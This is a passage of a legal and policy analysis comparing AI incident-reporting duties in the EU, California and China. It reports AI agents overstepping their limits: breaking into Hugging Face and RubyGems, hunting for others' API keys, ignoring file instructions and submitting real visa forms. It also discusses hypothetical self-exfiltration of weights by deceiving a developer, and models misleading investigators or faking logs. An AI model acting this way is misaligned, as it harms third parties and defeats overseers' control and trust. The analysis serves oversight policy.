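The gap is even longer for RubyGems. The attack became public on 12 May, and OpenAI had confirmed its agents' role by 12 September. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, the report was due on 17 May at the earliest and 17 September at the latest, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Even the later date had passed when Euractiv published the Commission's confirmation that there was no report. OpenAI can no longer claim that it didn't know, so its best defence is that the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

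### Companies that fail to look

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives companies a reason not to look too hard for incidents. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If OpenAI had been running it during the tests, any reporting deadline would have started earlier.

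In the EU, a developer with no monitoring may never start the reporting deadline, but it is already breaking the law, because Article 55 requires it to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them. Signatories of the Code also promise to review media reports and social media posts. Mensfeld's announcement in May was public, and many of the packages had "oai" in their name or author details. Anyone can type those letters, so this didn't prove that OpenAI was involved, but it was a good reason for the company to check its logs.

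OpenAI had an even better reason after 21 July, when it knew that its agents could break into other companies' systems. Willison thinks OpenAI either still couldn't find the RubyGems attack in its records or found it and chose not to tell the registry. If OpenAI couldn't find the attack, that would suggest a failure to keep track of incidents. If it did find the attack, and the attack was serious enough to report, the deadline had started before September.

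On 31 July, after the first OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools in place to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission had taken the same position when it published its reporting template.

SB 53 imposes no general duty to look for incidents. A court might decide that a developer "discovers" an incident when it would have found it with reasonable care, by analogy with the California rule that starts the limitation period for many lawsuits when the victim should have suspected wrongdoing. But that rule protects victims from losing claims they didn't know they had, and extending it to a developer's reporting duty would be a considerable step, even under a law that courts must interpret liberally. For large developers, the safety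 framework matters more. If a company promises in its framework to monitor every test and then skips some, the Attorney General can seek a fine whether or not the company discovered an incident.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor their networks and keep logs for at least six months, so a Chinese company that heard in September about an attack in May should still have the records. The four-hour reporting deadline runs from detection, which makes it less clear whether an operator that honestly missed an incident risks the heavier penalties for late reporting. It would more likely face a penalty for poor monitoring.

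The European Commission may not need to establish when OpenAI became aware of each incident. According to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, which suggests that it still didn't have a complete list. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory the Commission wouldn't have to prove that a report was late, but it would still have to overcome the Act's exemption for research.

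### How close the link to the harm must be

A late discovery also makes it harder to show that a model caused a particular harm, because months of other events have happened since the model acted. Suppose an AI agent steals a key from a software registry in May and leaves it on a public message board. A criminal finds the key and uses it to publish a poisoned update. The update shuts down a regional hospital booking system for a day, and a patient who misses urgent treatment dies. In September, the developer finds the agent's message in its logs.

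In the EU, the developer probably has to report the death. A serious incident is defined as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, though DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague and undefined terms. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, but by analogy its test is whether the patient would have died in this way without the agent's theft. The patient probably would not have, because the criminal used the key the agent stole.

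The developer could object that the criminal set out to do harm, while the doctor in the guidance's example made an honest mistake by trusting the system's wrong reading of a scan. But a stolen key is dangerous because somebody may misuse it, so "indirectly" should cover this case. A signatory of the Code would also need only a reasonable suspicion. If it found the message on 7 September and could already see the connection to the death, its report would be due by 17 September.

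California's wording is tighter. Loss of control must be "causing" death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it "results in" death or bodily injury. Neither phrase includes indirect causes. Elsewhere in SB 53, a catastrophic risk need only be one to which a developer's work would "materially contribute", so a court could infer that the legislature wanted a closer link here. In negligence cases, California courts ask whether someone's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a stranger's unforeseeable crime can break the chain of causation. The developer could reasonably argue that the criminal caused the death.

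SB 53 also doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. A company that thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its agent's theft led to the death has to report under the Code, but its duty under SB 53 is unclear. It would be wise to report anyway, since a report can be a few sentences long and a wrong guess does little harm. The problem doesn't arise in the deception category because that category doesn't require harm.

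In China, the booking system's operator would have to report the outage within four hours if it disrupted medical care for more than 100,000 people or caused direct losses above RMB 5 million. The four hours would start when staff detected the outage, months before anyone found the agent's message. This duty would apply whether the update came from a criminal, an agent or a careless employee, so the operator wouldn't have to trace the outage to an AI model.

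The patient's death wouldn't change whether the incident meets the numerical thresholds, but new information about the damage could. Suppose the operator first estimates its losses at RMB 3 million and treats the incident as ordinary, then learns in September that the real figure is RMB 6 million. The measures don't clearly cover an incident that moves into a higher grade after several months. The sensible reading is that the operator has four hours to report after learning the new figure, and it should keep the earlier estimate to show that it wasn't hiding anything.

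## Theft of model weights

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to someone being injured. A developer can discover a theft within hours and still not know years later whether it has hurt anyone. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have five days to report the theft itself. In China, whether the developer must report may depend on how much money it loses from the theft, even though it still has its own copy of the weights.

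### Why a copy matters before anyone misuses it

When people use a closed model, their requests pass through the developer's servers. Filters block some of the dangerous requests, logs record the rest, and staff can close abusive accounts. A copy on a thief's server has none of these safeguards. The thief can also train the copy further to stop refusing dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the computing power that the original training needed. If the model hasn't been released yet, the developer may not have finished building the safeguards.

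A developer can cancel a stolen password, but it can't disable stolen weights. They keep working on any suitable hardware, and the thief can make more copies. Police who seize one hard drive won't know whether other copies exist.

The developer may also never learn what the thief does with the model. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that attackers wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. The exception is a model that was not yet on the market and offers the best performance for its price. If Banerjee is right, most thieves would use a stolen model quietly, perhaps to find flaws in other people's software, and the developer would have no logs of that use.

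80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview with the director of a research centre at RAND, describes many ways to steal model weights, from recruiting insiders to attacking through a supplier. RAND also wrote a widely used scale of five security levels for model weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers.

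Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. But in an August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop them. If so, a government that wants a particular model has a fair chance of stealing it and would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

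### California: no report until someone is injured

Suppose an intruder logs in with an engineer's password on 2 March and copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model. The developer finds out at 10 a.m. on 9 March. It blocks the password and calls the police, and it sees no sign that anyone has used the copy.

The developer has no duty to report the theft to Cal OES, because SB 53 covers weight theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the developer has no duty to report it there either.

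Suppose criminals use the stolen copy in November to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. On 20 November, investigators tell the developer that the attackers used its model. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the developer has until 5 December to report it. The developer had no duty to report in March, so the injury creates that duty for the first time. SB 53 sets no limit on how much time may pass between the theft and the injury.

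The developer could argue that the criminals, not the theft, caused the injury. This defence is weaker than it would be for most stolen goods, because misuse of the model is the main danger that weight theft creates. The greater obstacle is establishing that the hospital's attackers used this particular model, and the developer can't help much with that without logs from the thief's server.

The catastrophic risk category is unlikely to apply any sooner. Under SB 53, a developer's "storage" of a model can create a catastrophic risk, so poor security could be the source of one. But the category requires actual harm from an incident in which a frontier model does something on the law's list, such as attacking a computer system without human supervision. On 2 March a person copied a file without any action by the model.

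The value of the weights doesn't change this. SB 53 counts intangible property towards its $1 billion threshold, but even the theft of weights that cost $1.5 billion to train would qualify only if a model had done one of the things the law lists.

The theft could meet that element if an AI agent carried it out on its own. SB 53 requires the incident to involve "a frontier model", but doesn't expressly require the model to be the victim's. If another company's agent broke in without human supervision and took weights worth more than $1 billion, the victim's storage of them would arguably have contributed to a catastrophic loss. The break-ins of 2026 make this scenario plausible, but the victim could object that it still has its weights and so has lost no property.

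The 24-hour rule can't fill the gap, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents.

Two other parts of SB 53 apply even if a developer does not report a theft. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. If the intruder got in because the developer had ignored its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a fine. SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer in the example may keep the theft from Cal OES, but it would risk breaking this rule if it told the public in April that its weights were secure.

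### The EU: five days under the Code

If the developer has signed the Code, its first report to the AI Office is due by 14 March, five days after it discovered the theft. The Code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach.

The five-day deadline probably applies when an intruder steals a model's weights. A signatory could object that the deadline applies if the "involvement" of its model led to the breach, and that here the model was only what the intruder took. But the glossary in the EU AI Office's text of the Code defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The drafters are unlikely to have mentioned an unauthorised actor if they meant to cover only models that copy themselves.

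Under the Code, a developer sends updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved. The glossary treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer could therefore stop the updates although the thief still has the model and nobody can recall the copy. It would need to explain how it had reduced the risk from a copy it doesn't control, for example by helping software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit.

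### Whether stolen weights are one of the Act's four harms

The AI Act itself is a much weaker basis for reporting a theft of model weights. The theft has not caused death, illness or a failure of critical infrastructure, so a report would have to rely on harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights.

Theft of model weights does not seem to qualify as serious harm to property, though that category is a closer fit. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, such harm depends on whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose. The developer can, because the original weights work exactly as before.

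The best reply is that weights are valuable partly because nobody else has them. If the intended purpose is to sell access to a model that competitors can't copy, a theft could defeat that purpose without changing the file. This argument is fairly convincing if the thief posts the weights online, because the developer can never make them secret again. The guidance also considers whether the damage is permanent and whether it has "ripple effects". But the argument is weak if, as in the example, one intruder has a copy and nobody has seen it used.

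Under the guidance, the loss should also exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. The developer made the weights instead of buying them, so the nearest substitute is probably what they cost to make. If training cost $400 million, the loss would have to exceed $20 million. A public leak of a new model could easily cost that much in sales, while after a secret theft the developer might lose only what it spends on the investigation. Even a large loss wouldn't be enough on its own, because the main test in the guidance is loss of use.

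Weight theft might also count as a serious incident because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the guidance quotes, expressly includes breaches of intellectual property rights. The AI Act's definition is otherwise similar but omits those words, which suggests that lawmakers didn't want every stolen trade secret to count. The Commission also looks for large-scale interference, and one company's loss doesn't fit that description well.

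Theft of model weights could affect the rights of people whose data the model was trained on. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and EU data protection authorities don't accept that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. If the thief could extract the medical details of thousands of real people from the weights, the theft might be a serious incident even without the Code. The developer would need some evidence that its model had memorised such details.

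The EU AI Act's definition also requires an AI *system*, and a file in storage may not be part of one. The Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* offers little help, because it refers only to a model's "development or use" and deals with cybersecurity in a separate sentence. Storing the weights could count as part of development, but the EU definition doesn't mention "storage", as California's does.

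A developer that has not signed the Code therefore probably has no duty to report the theft in the example. It could also argue that the Act does not cover the stolen model because it was unreleased, a point on which lawyers disagree. The developer may still have broken the Act's separate duty to protect its models against theft, but the AI Office might not learn of this without a report.

### China: what kind of data, and what it is worth

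If the incident is at least "relatively major", a Chinese developer in the same position would have until 2 p.m. on 9 March to report it, four hours after discovering the theft. Copying the weights should count as harm, because theft damages the confidentiality of data even if the file stays intact, and the measures' annex lists data theft alongside leaks. It is harder to determine whether weights are important data and how much the developer has lost.

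Model weights are data under China's Data Security Law, which covers any electronic record of information. The weights of an ordinary chatbot probably don't fall into the much narrower category of "important data", because Chinese companies publish the weights of very capable models, and the theft of a similar model could hardly threaten the country.

The case for treating weights as important data is stronger if the model is well ahead of anything public or was built to find flaws in software. China's national standard for classifying data treats information that bears on the country's scientific strength or international competitiveness as a candidate for important data. Weights could also qualify if the model could be made to reproduce sensitive training data, such as detailed maps of the power grid. A commercial model's weights would rarely count as core data unless the state used the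 model for sensitive work.

A developer could argue that it had no reason to treat its weights as important data if its regulator never told it that they were. Under China's rules on sending data abroad, companies similarly don't have to seek a security assessment for data that no authority has identified as important. The incident reporting measures contain no such exception, so this is only an analogy. Even if the weights qualify, Zhong Lun's reading of the annex is that the theft may be reportable only if it poses a serious enough threat.

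That makes the RMB 5 million threshold for direct economic loss important, but China has no settled way to calculate the direct loss from a copied file. Chinese criminal law on trade secrets offers some guidance. If a thief has obtained a secret but not yet used or disclosed it, a court can base the loss on a reasonable licence fee. If the secret has become public, the court can consider its whole commercial value, including what it cost to develop. The owner's spending on restoring its systems' security also counts towards the loss.

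Suppose the developer spent RMB 600 million (about $84 million) on the model. It pays RMB 3 million to investigate the break-in and rebuild the affected servers, and a company that wanted its own copy of the weights would have paid RMB 40 million for a licence. The choice of method then decides everything:

| How the developer values its loss | Direct loss | Grade | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
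| Nothing lost, since it still has the weights | RMB 0 | Ordinary | No |
| Cost of the investigation and repairs | RMB 3 million | Ordinary | No |
| Repairs plus a reasonable licence fee | RMB 43 million | Major | Yes, within 4 hours |
| Repairs plus the full cost of development | RMB 603 million | Particularly major | Yes, within 4 hours |

Development cost is the least convincing measure in this example because the developer can still sell the model. It would be more convincing if the thief published the weights and customers stopped paying for access. Zero is also hard to defend, since the company has at least paid for the repairs.

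The licence fee best reflects what the thief gained, but it is not obviously a *direct loss* to the developer. The thief would probably never have bought a licence, and the developer may lose few customers, given Banerjee's point about the cost of running a model. A regulator could reply that the trade secret rules accept a licence fee because the owner's real loss is so hard to prove. The fee would be much lower if the developer had planned to publish the weights two months later, as many Chinese companies do, because the thief would have gained only a two-month head start.

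Nobody could settle the valuation by 2 p.m., so the developer should send the CAC a short report and correct the figure later, especially if the model is powerful enough to fall under the annex's catch-all for threats to national security. It should also tell the police straight away, because copying the weights is very likely a crime. According to Zhong Lun, the duty to report a suspected crime to the police doesn't depend on the incident's grade. A Chinese authority would therefore probably hear about the theft even if the developer valued its loss at RMB 3 million.

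### An employee, the model itself, or an outsider with a login

Small changes to the facts can change the answers a good deal. This table assumes that nobody is injured and that the developer has signed the Code:

| What happens | California | EU Code | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights | No report | 5 days | Depends on the type of data and its value |
| The model copies itself to an outside server | Possibly 15 days, if it deceived the developer | 5 days | Depends on the type of data and its value |
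| An intruder reaches the stored weights, but nobody can prove copying | No report | 5 days | Depends on the threat and the cost |
| Outsiders use the model without permission | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| A competitor imitates the model through mass querying | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

An employee who steals model weights should count as an "unauthorised actor". A developer could argue otherwise if the employee was allowed to open the weights, but permission to run a model at work does not include permission to take it home. The Code's glossary also lists disgruntled staff and industrial spies among the insider threats that signatories should consider. In China, the duty to report does not depend on whether hacking was involved.

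Insider theft can also go unnoticed for weeks, which delays reporting. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its AI technology. Companies often find such copying only when they check the computer of someone who has left, and the Code's five-day reporting period would start only when the company learned what the employee had taken.

### When the model copies itself out

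If a model sends its own weights to a rented server abroad, the Code expressly covers the incident, and the model's involvement is indisputable.

A model copying its own weights is the only kind of weight theft that developers might have to report in California before anyone is hurt. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes an injury, but deception of the developer can be reportable without one. A model would probably have to deceive its developer to copy such a huge file without permission, for example by disguising the transfer as a routine backup. If it did so outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it. A model that can escape and keep running where its developer can't switch it off is a clear example of that risk.

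SB 53's catastrophic risk category could also apply, because it lists evading the developer's control and conduct that would be theft if a human did it. A model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems does the first and probably the second. If the developer could show a loss of more than $1 billion in intangible property, the theft might be reportable even if no one was injured. But the developer would lose very little if it found and deleted the copy within an hour.

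China's measures treat the loss of model weights much like any other leak, because they cover leaks caused by software defects as well as theft. The developer would have to value the loss as it would for any other leak, and the fact that an AI model had escaped would matter only under the catch-all for serious threats.

### Access without proof of copying

An intruder may reach the server that holds the weights without leaving clear evidence of a copy. Network records can help the developer find out, because a full copy is a large transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the records show no transfer that large, the intruder probably didn't take the full model, but the developer can't be sure of this if the intruder deleted records.

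The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so a signatory that knows an intruder opened the stored weights should report within five days, even if it cannot prove the weights were transferred. SB 53 also mentions unauthorised access separately from exfiltration, but either is reportable only if it results in an injury.

Using a model is different from having access to its weights, as a case at Anthropic in April 2026 illustrates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model.

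One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online location, partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had affected Anthropic's own systems. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and blamed a contractor, predictable web addresses and shared passwords.

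Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights or could have done so. It sent requests to a model that stayed on servers it did not control. This is much less serious than theft because, once Anthropic knew where to look, it could still see what the group was doing and, in principle, shut it out.

SB 53 clearly didn't require a report, because nobody was injured. The access doesn't fit the Code's definition of exfiltration, but Anthropic, a signatory, might still have considered it another kind of serious cybersecurity breach. In that case, its report was due on 26 April at the latest, five days after Bloomberg's article. The case for reporting would have been much stronger if the group had used the model to attack somebody. For a Chinese developer, the same access would probably have been an ordinary incident, because no personal data was lost and the direct cost was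 small.

### Imitation through mass querying

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

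The result can resemble a theft, because the imitator gets some of the original model's abilities, doesn't have to keep its safeguards, and can't be made to give the abilities back. But the imitation is usually incomplete, and the developer can detect the campaign from its record of every question and block the accounts.

None of the three laws fits distillation well. The weights stay in secure storage, so there is no exfiltration under the Code and no unauthorised access to weights under SB 53. A signatory could treat a campaign with thousands of fake accounts as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the model was answering questions, as the developer built it to do. In China, the developer would struggle to identify any harm to its network or data. If the imitator had paid for the queries, the developer would also struggle to show a direct loss, because the campaign would have brought in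 money. Sales lost later to a cheaper imitation look more like an indirect loss.

A distillation campaign can still be worth reporting voluntarily, because the imitator may be querying several companies' models and each company sees only the queries sent to its own.

### Other laws that could force disclosure

Several general laws might require a developer to disclose a theft of weights sooner than the AI laws do. In the United States, securities rules adopted in 2023 give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it is material to investors, and the theft of a flagship model's weights would probably qualify. The EU's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, counts any event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data as an incident, as the European Commission's draft guidance notes. The directive covers only certain sectors, but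 these include cloud computing and data centres, so a developer that also sells cloud services could be subject to it. The detailed EU rules for such companies treat an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets. The company would then have to send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, even if the theft had injured no one and left the weights usable. If the weights contained personal data, EU data protection law could require a separate notification within 72 hours.

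## Proposals to widen the reporting duties

Most proposals since the summer of 2026 would require developers to report AI agents that escape their limits, even if nobody gets hurt. On 3 August, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face, asked California for a stronger law.

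Slow disclosures have since strengthened the case. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI learned that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

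### OpenAI's request and Newsom's order

OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The law's incident categories don't exclude unreleased models, so the bigger changes would be the monitoring duty and a new kind of reportable event. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defines that event as conduct that "could" bypass an outside organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

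Because OpenAI's request uses the word "could", nobody would have to prove damage, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable. But the conduct has to threaten both a third party's security and its confidential information. Agents that fill a public wiki with messages may threaten neither, so the wording probably wouldn't have covered the wiki episode that outside researchers revealed two weeks after OpenAI published its request. A model that deceives only its own developer wouldn't be covered either, because it doesn't threaten a third party.

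Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, told California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. One requested change was a new definition of a critical safety incident that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and covers those that large developers had recently reported.

The agency's report, published on 18 November, recommends expanding incident reporting, as the Governor of California announced. It also recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

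Writing a definition to fit the previous summer's incidents would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, but it could also repeat the law's original mistake. The legislature based the four existing categories on particular disasters it imagined, and the first real incidents didn't match them.

### Reporting whatever changes the picture of risk

Arnold and Llerena would avoid that problem by requiring developers to report the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. This would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but that a report shouldn't depend on proving either.

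This is a good principle for a legislature, but a compliance officer would struggle to apply it because they can't easily predict what will surprise a regulator. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to have the power to write detailed rules and revise them, adding new kinds of event as they appear and dropping those that have become well understood. California has been reluctant to delegate such choices. Amendments to SB 53 in 2025 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's definition of a developer by regulation, according to the bill analysis on California Compute (2025).

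Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain much more. After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders needed to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53's "short and plain statement" need not include any of this. Arnold and Llerena would also give authorities investigative powers, since an authority often can't know what to ask until after an event.

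*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, concentrates on making the existing law work. It describes the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These improvements would help with any incident that reaches Cal OES, but wouldn't bring in reports of incidents the law doesn't cover.

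### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most complete list of changes comes from a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI, a think tank, in September 2026. It addresses both the EU and the American states. The left column gives its recommendations, and the right column sets each one against the current rules:

| Recommendation | Gap it would close |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The EU's definition of a serious incident needs one of four harms, and three of California's four categories need an injury or a disaster |
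| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI only with its permission and within limits it had agreed with them |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | Four months passed before anyone publicly linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI |
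| Specify which data developers must preserve | A company may have deleted the relevant logs before it hears of the harm |
| Test "safe harbours" that encourage early, candid reports | A full account of what went wrong can be used against the company that wrote it |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Neither the EU nor California makes anyone warn other developers |

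Proposals on tracing and data preservation may matter more in practice than those on near misses, which have attracted the most attention. A developer can't report an attack if it doesn't know its agents carried it out, and it can't explain the attack if the records are gone. One way to improve tracing would be to have an agent's internet traffic carry a code identifying its developer, so that the victim of an attack knows whom to contact.

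An agent that has learned to fake its logs might also learn to remove such a code. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) warns that models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Developers should therefore keep the evidence where their models can't alter it.

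### Smaller models and victims abroad

Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, have a more basic objection to the current laws. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model does not account for how independently an agent acts, where people use it or which tools it has, all of which also affect how dangerous it is. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, SB 53 might not require anyone to report it.

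California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies between a model's developer and its users, because the developer of a published model can't see what happens on other people's computers. They are right about who holds the information, but the number of companies involved is a problem. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, whereas people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. A duty that broad would need a high severity threshold, such as those China sets for network operators, to keep the number of reports manageable.

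Another gap concerns harm outside the three jurisdictions. None of the three laws gave Australia's government a right to be told about the Medicare breach. According to *Trust but Verify*, many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Until they pass their own laws, they will depend on the developer or another government to tell them. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

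### How the EU and China could widen their rules

The Commission has tried to widen the EU duty by interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as Fischer and Presta note, but the guidelines aren't binding. To make this reading binding, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the definition in Article 3(49), because the Commission can update some parts of the Act on its own but not that definition. Adding near misses to the Code of Practice would be quicker, but only signatories would then have to report them.

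China already has a wider, non-binding scheme in TC260's emergency response guide, which grades incidents partly by their harm to society. Regulators could make the guide mandatory, but it would still do little about an agent that escapes without damaging anything. To get reports of such escapes, the Cyberspace Administration would have to change the definition of a cybersecurity incident, which requires harm to a network, a system or data. Chinese regulators have also narrowed a proposed duty by removing the requirement to report to the authorities from their draft rules on companion chatbots.

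### Washington's voluntary definitions

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. No federal law clearly requires these disclosures, according to Fischer and Presta, so the demand has little legal force for now.

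The most useful federal contribution is a pair of definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "super intelligence" agents, the administration's term for highly capable AI agents. The ninth practice is to notify the government.

A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set for the task or for human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker told the agent to misbehave, for instance through instructions hidden on a web page, the agencies don't treat the agent's obedience as the primary cause of a control incident.

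The definition adds cases like one that Anthropic disclosed. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were never compromised. The episode looks very much like a control incident, and Anthropic reported it to the government even though it was hardly a cybersecurity incident.

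### What companies offer instead

OpenAI set up its own disclosure process in September 2026, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then review. A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

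OpenAI's reporting is in some ways better than reporting under the laws. OpenAI publishes its reports, so other developers can learn from them, and it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. An incident doesn't have to injure anyone to qualify. The first six cases included a model that searched GitHub for other people's exposed API keys, and agents that uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

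The weakness is in the cases that matter most to governments. Complex incidents involving third parties generally go on a slower track, and OpenAI, which also decides what qualifies, can delay details for security or legal reasons. An attack on another organisation could therefore take longer to become public than a model's attempt to hide its own mistakes.

OpenAI justified the framework by saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Both are partly right, because the Code has no category for a model that misbehaves without breaching security but does cover some of the incidents that OpenAI has treated as research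 findings.

Companies also share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The institute found the details of how the companies use it unclear.

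*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious private scheme, in which the frontier companies would jointly own an insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents. Because each company would help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a financial reason to question them closely. But an insurer owned by competitors has no obvious reason to publish what it finds.

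Large developers could make some of these promises enforceable without a new law by writing their disclosure deadlines into the safety frameworks that California's Attorney General enforces. OpenAI could do this to show its commitment to its new process.

### Objections to a wider duty

**Ordinary cybersecurity incidents**

Few of the proposals would make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which Cal OES says SB 53 isn't meant to do. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish AI incidents from ordinary ones by asking whether the AI system was the source. An AI agent breaking into another company meets that test, but the theft of an employee's laptop doesn't. The main exception is the theft of model weights, because the model is the target, but a law can name it explicitly.

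A notice of a few lines costs little, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send only that while they are still dealing with an incident, then a fuller report afterwards. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Finding out what happened is the main expense. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, a root cause analysis and an after-action report, and an independent investigation would cost more still. A careful developer would do most of this anyway, and GovAI would reserve independent investigations for sufficiently serious events.

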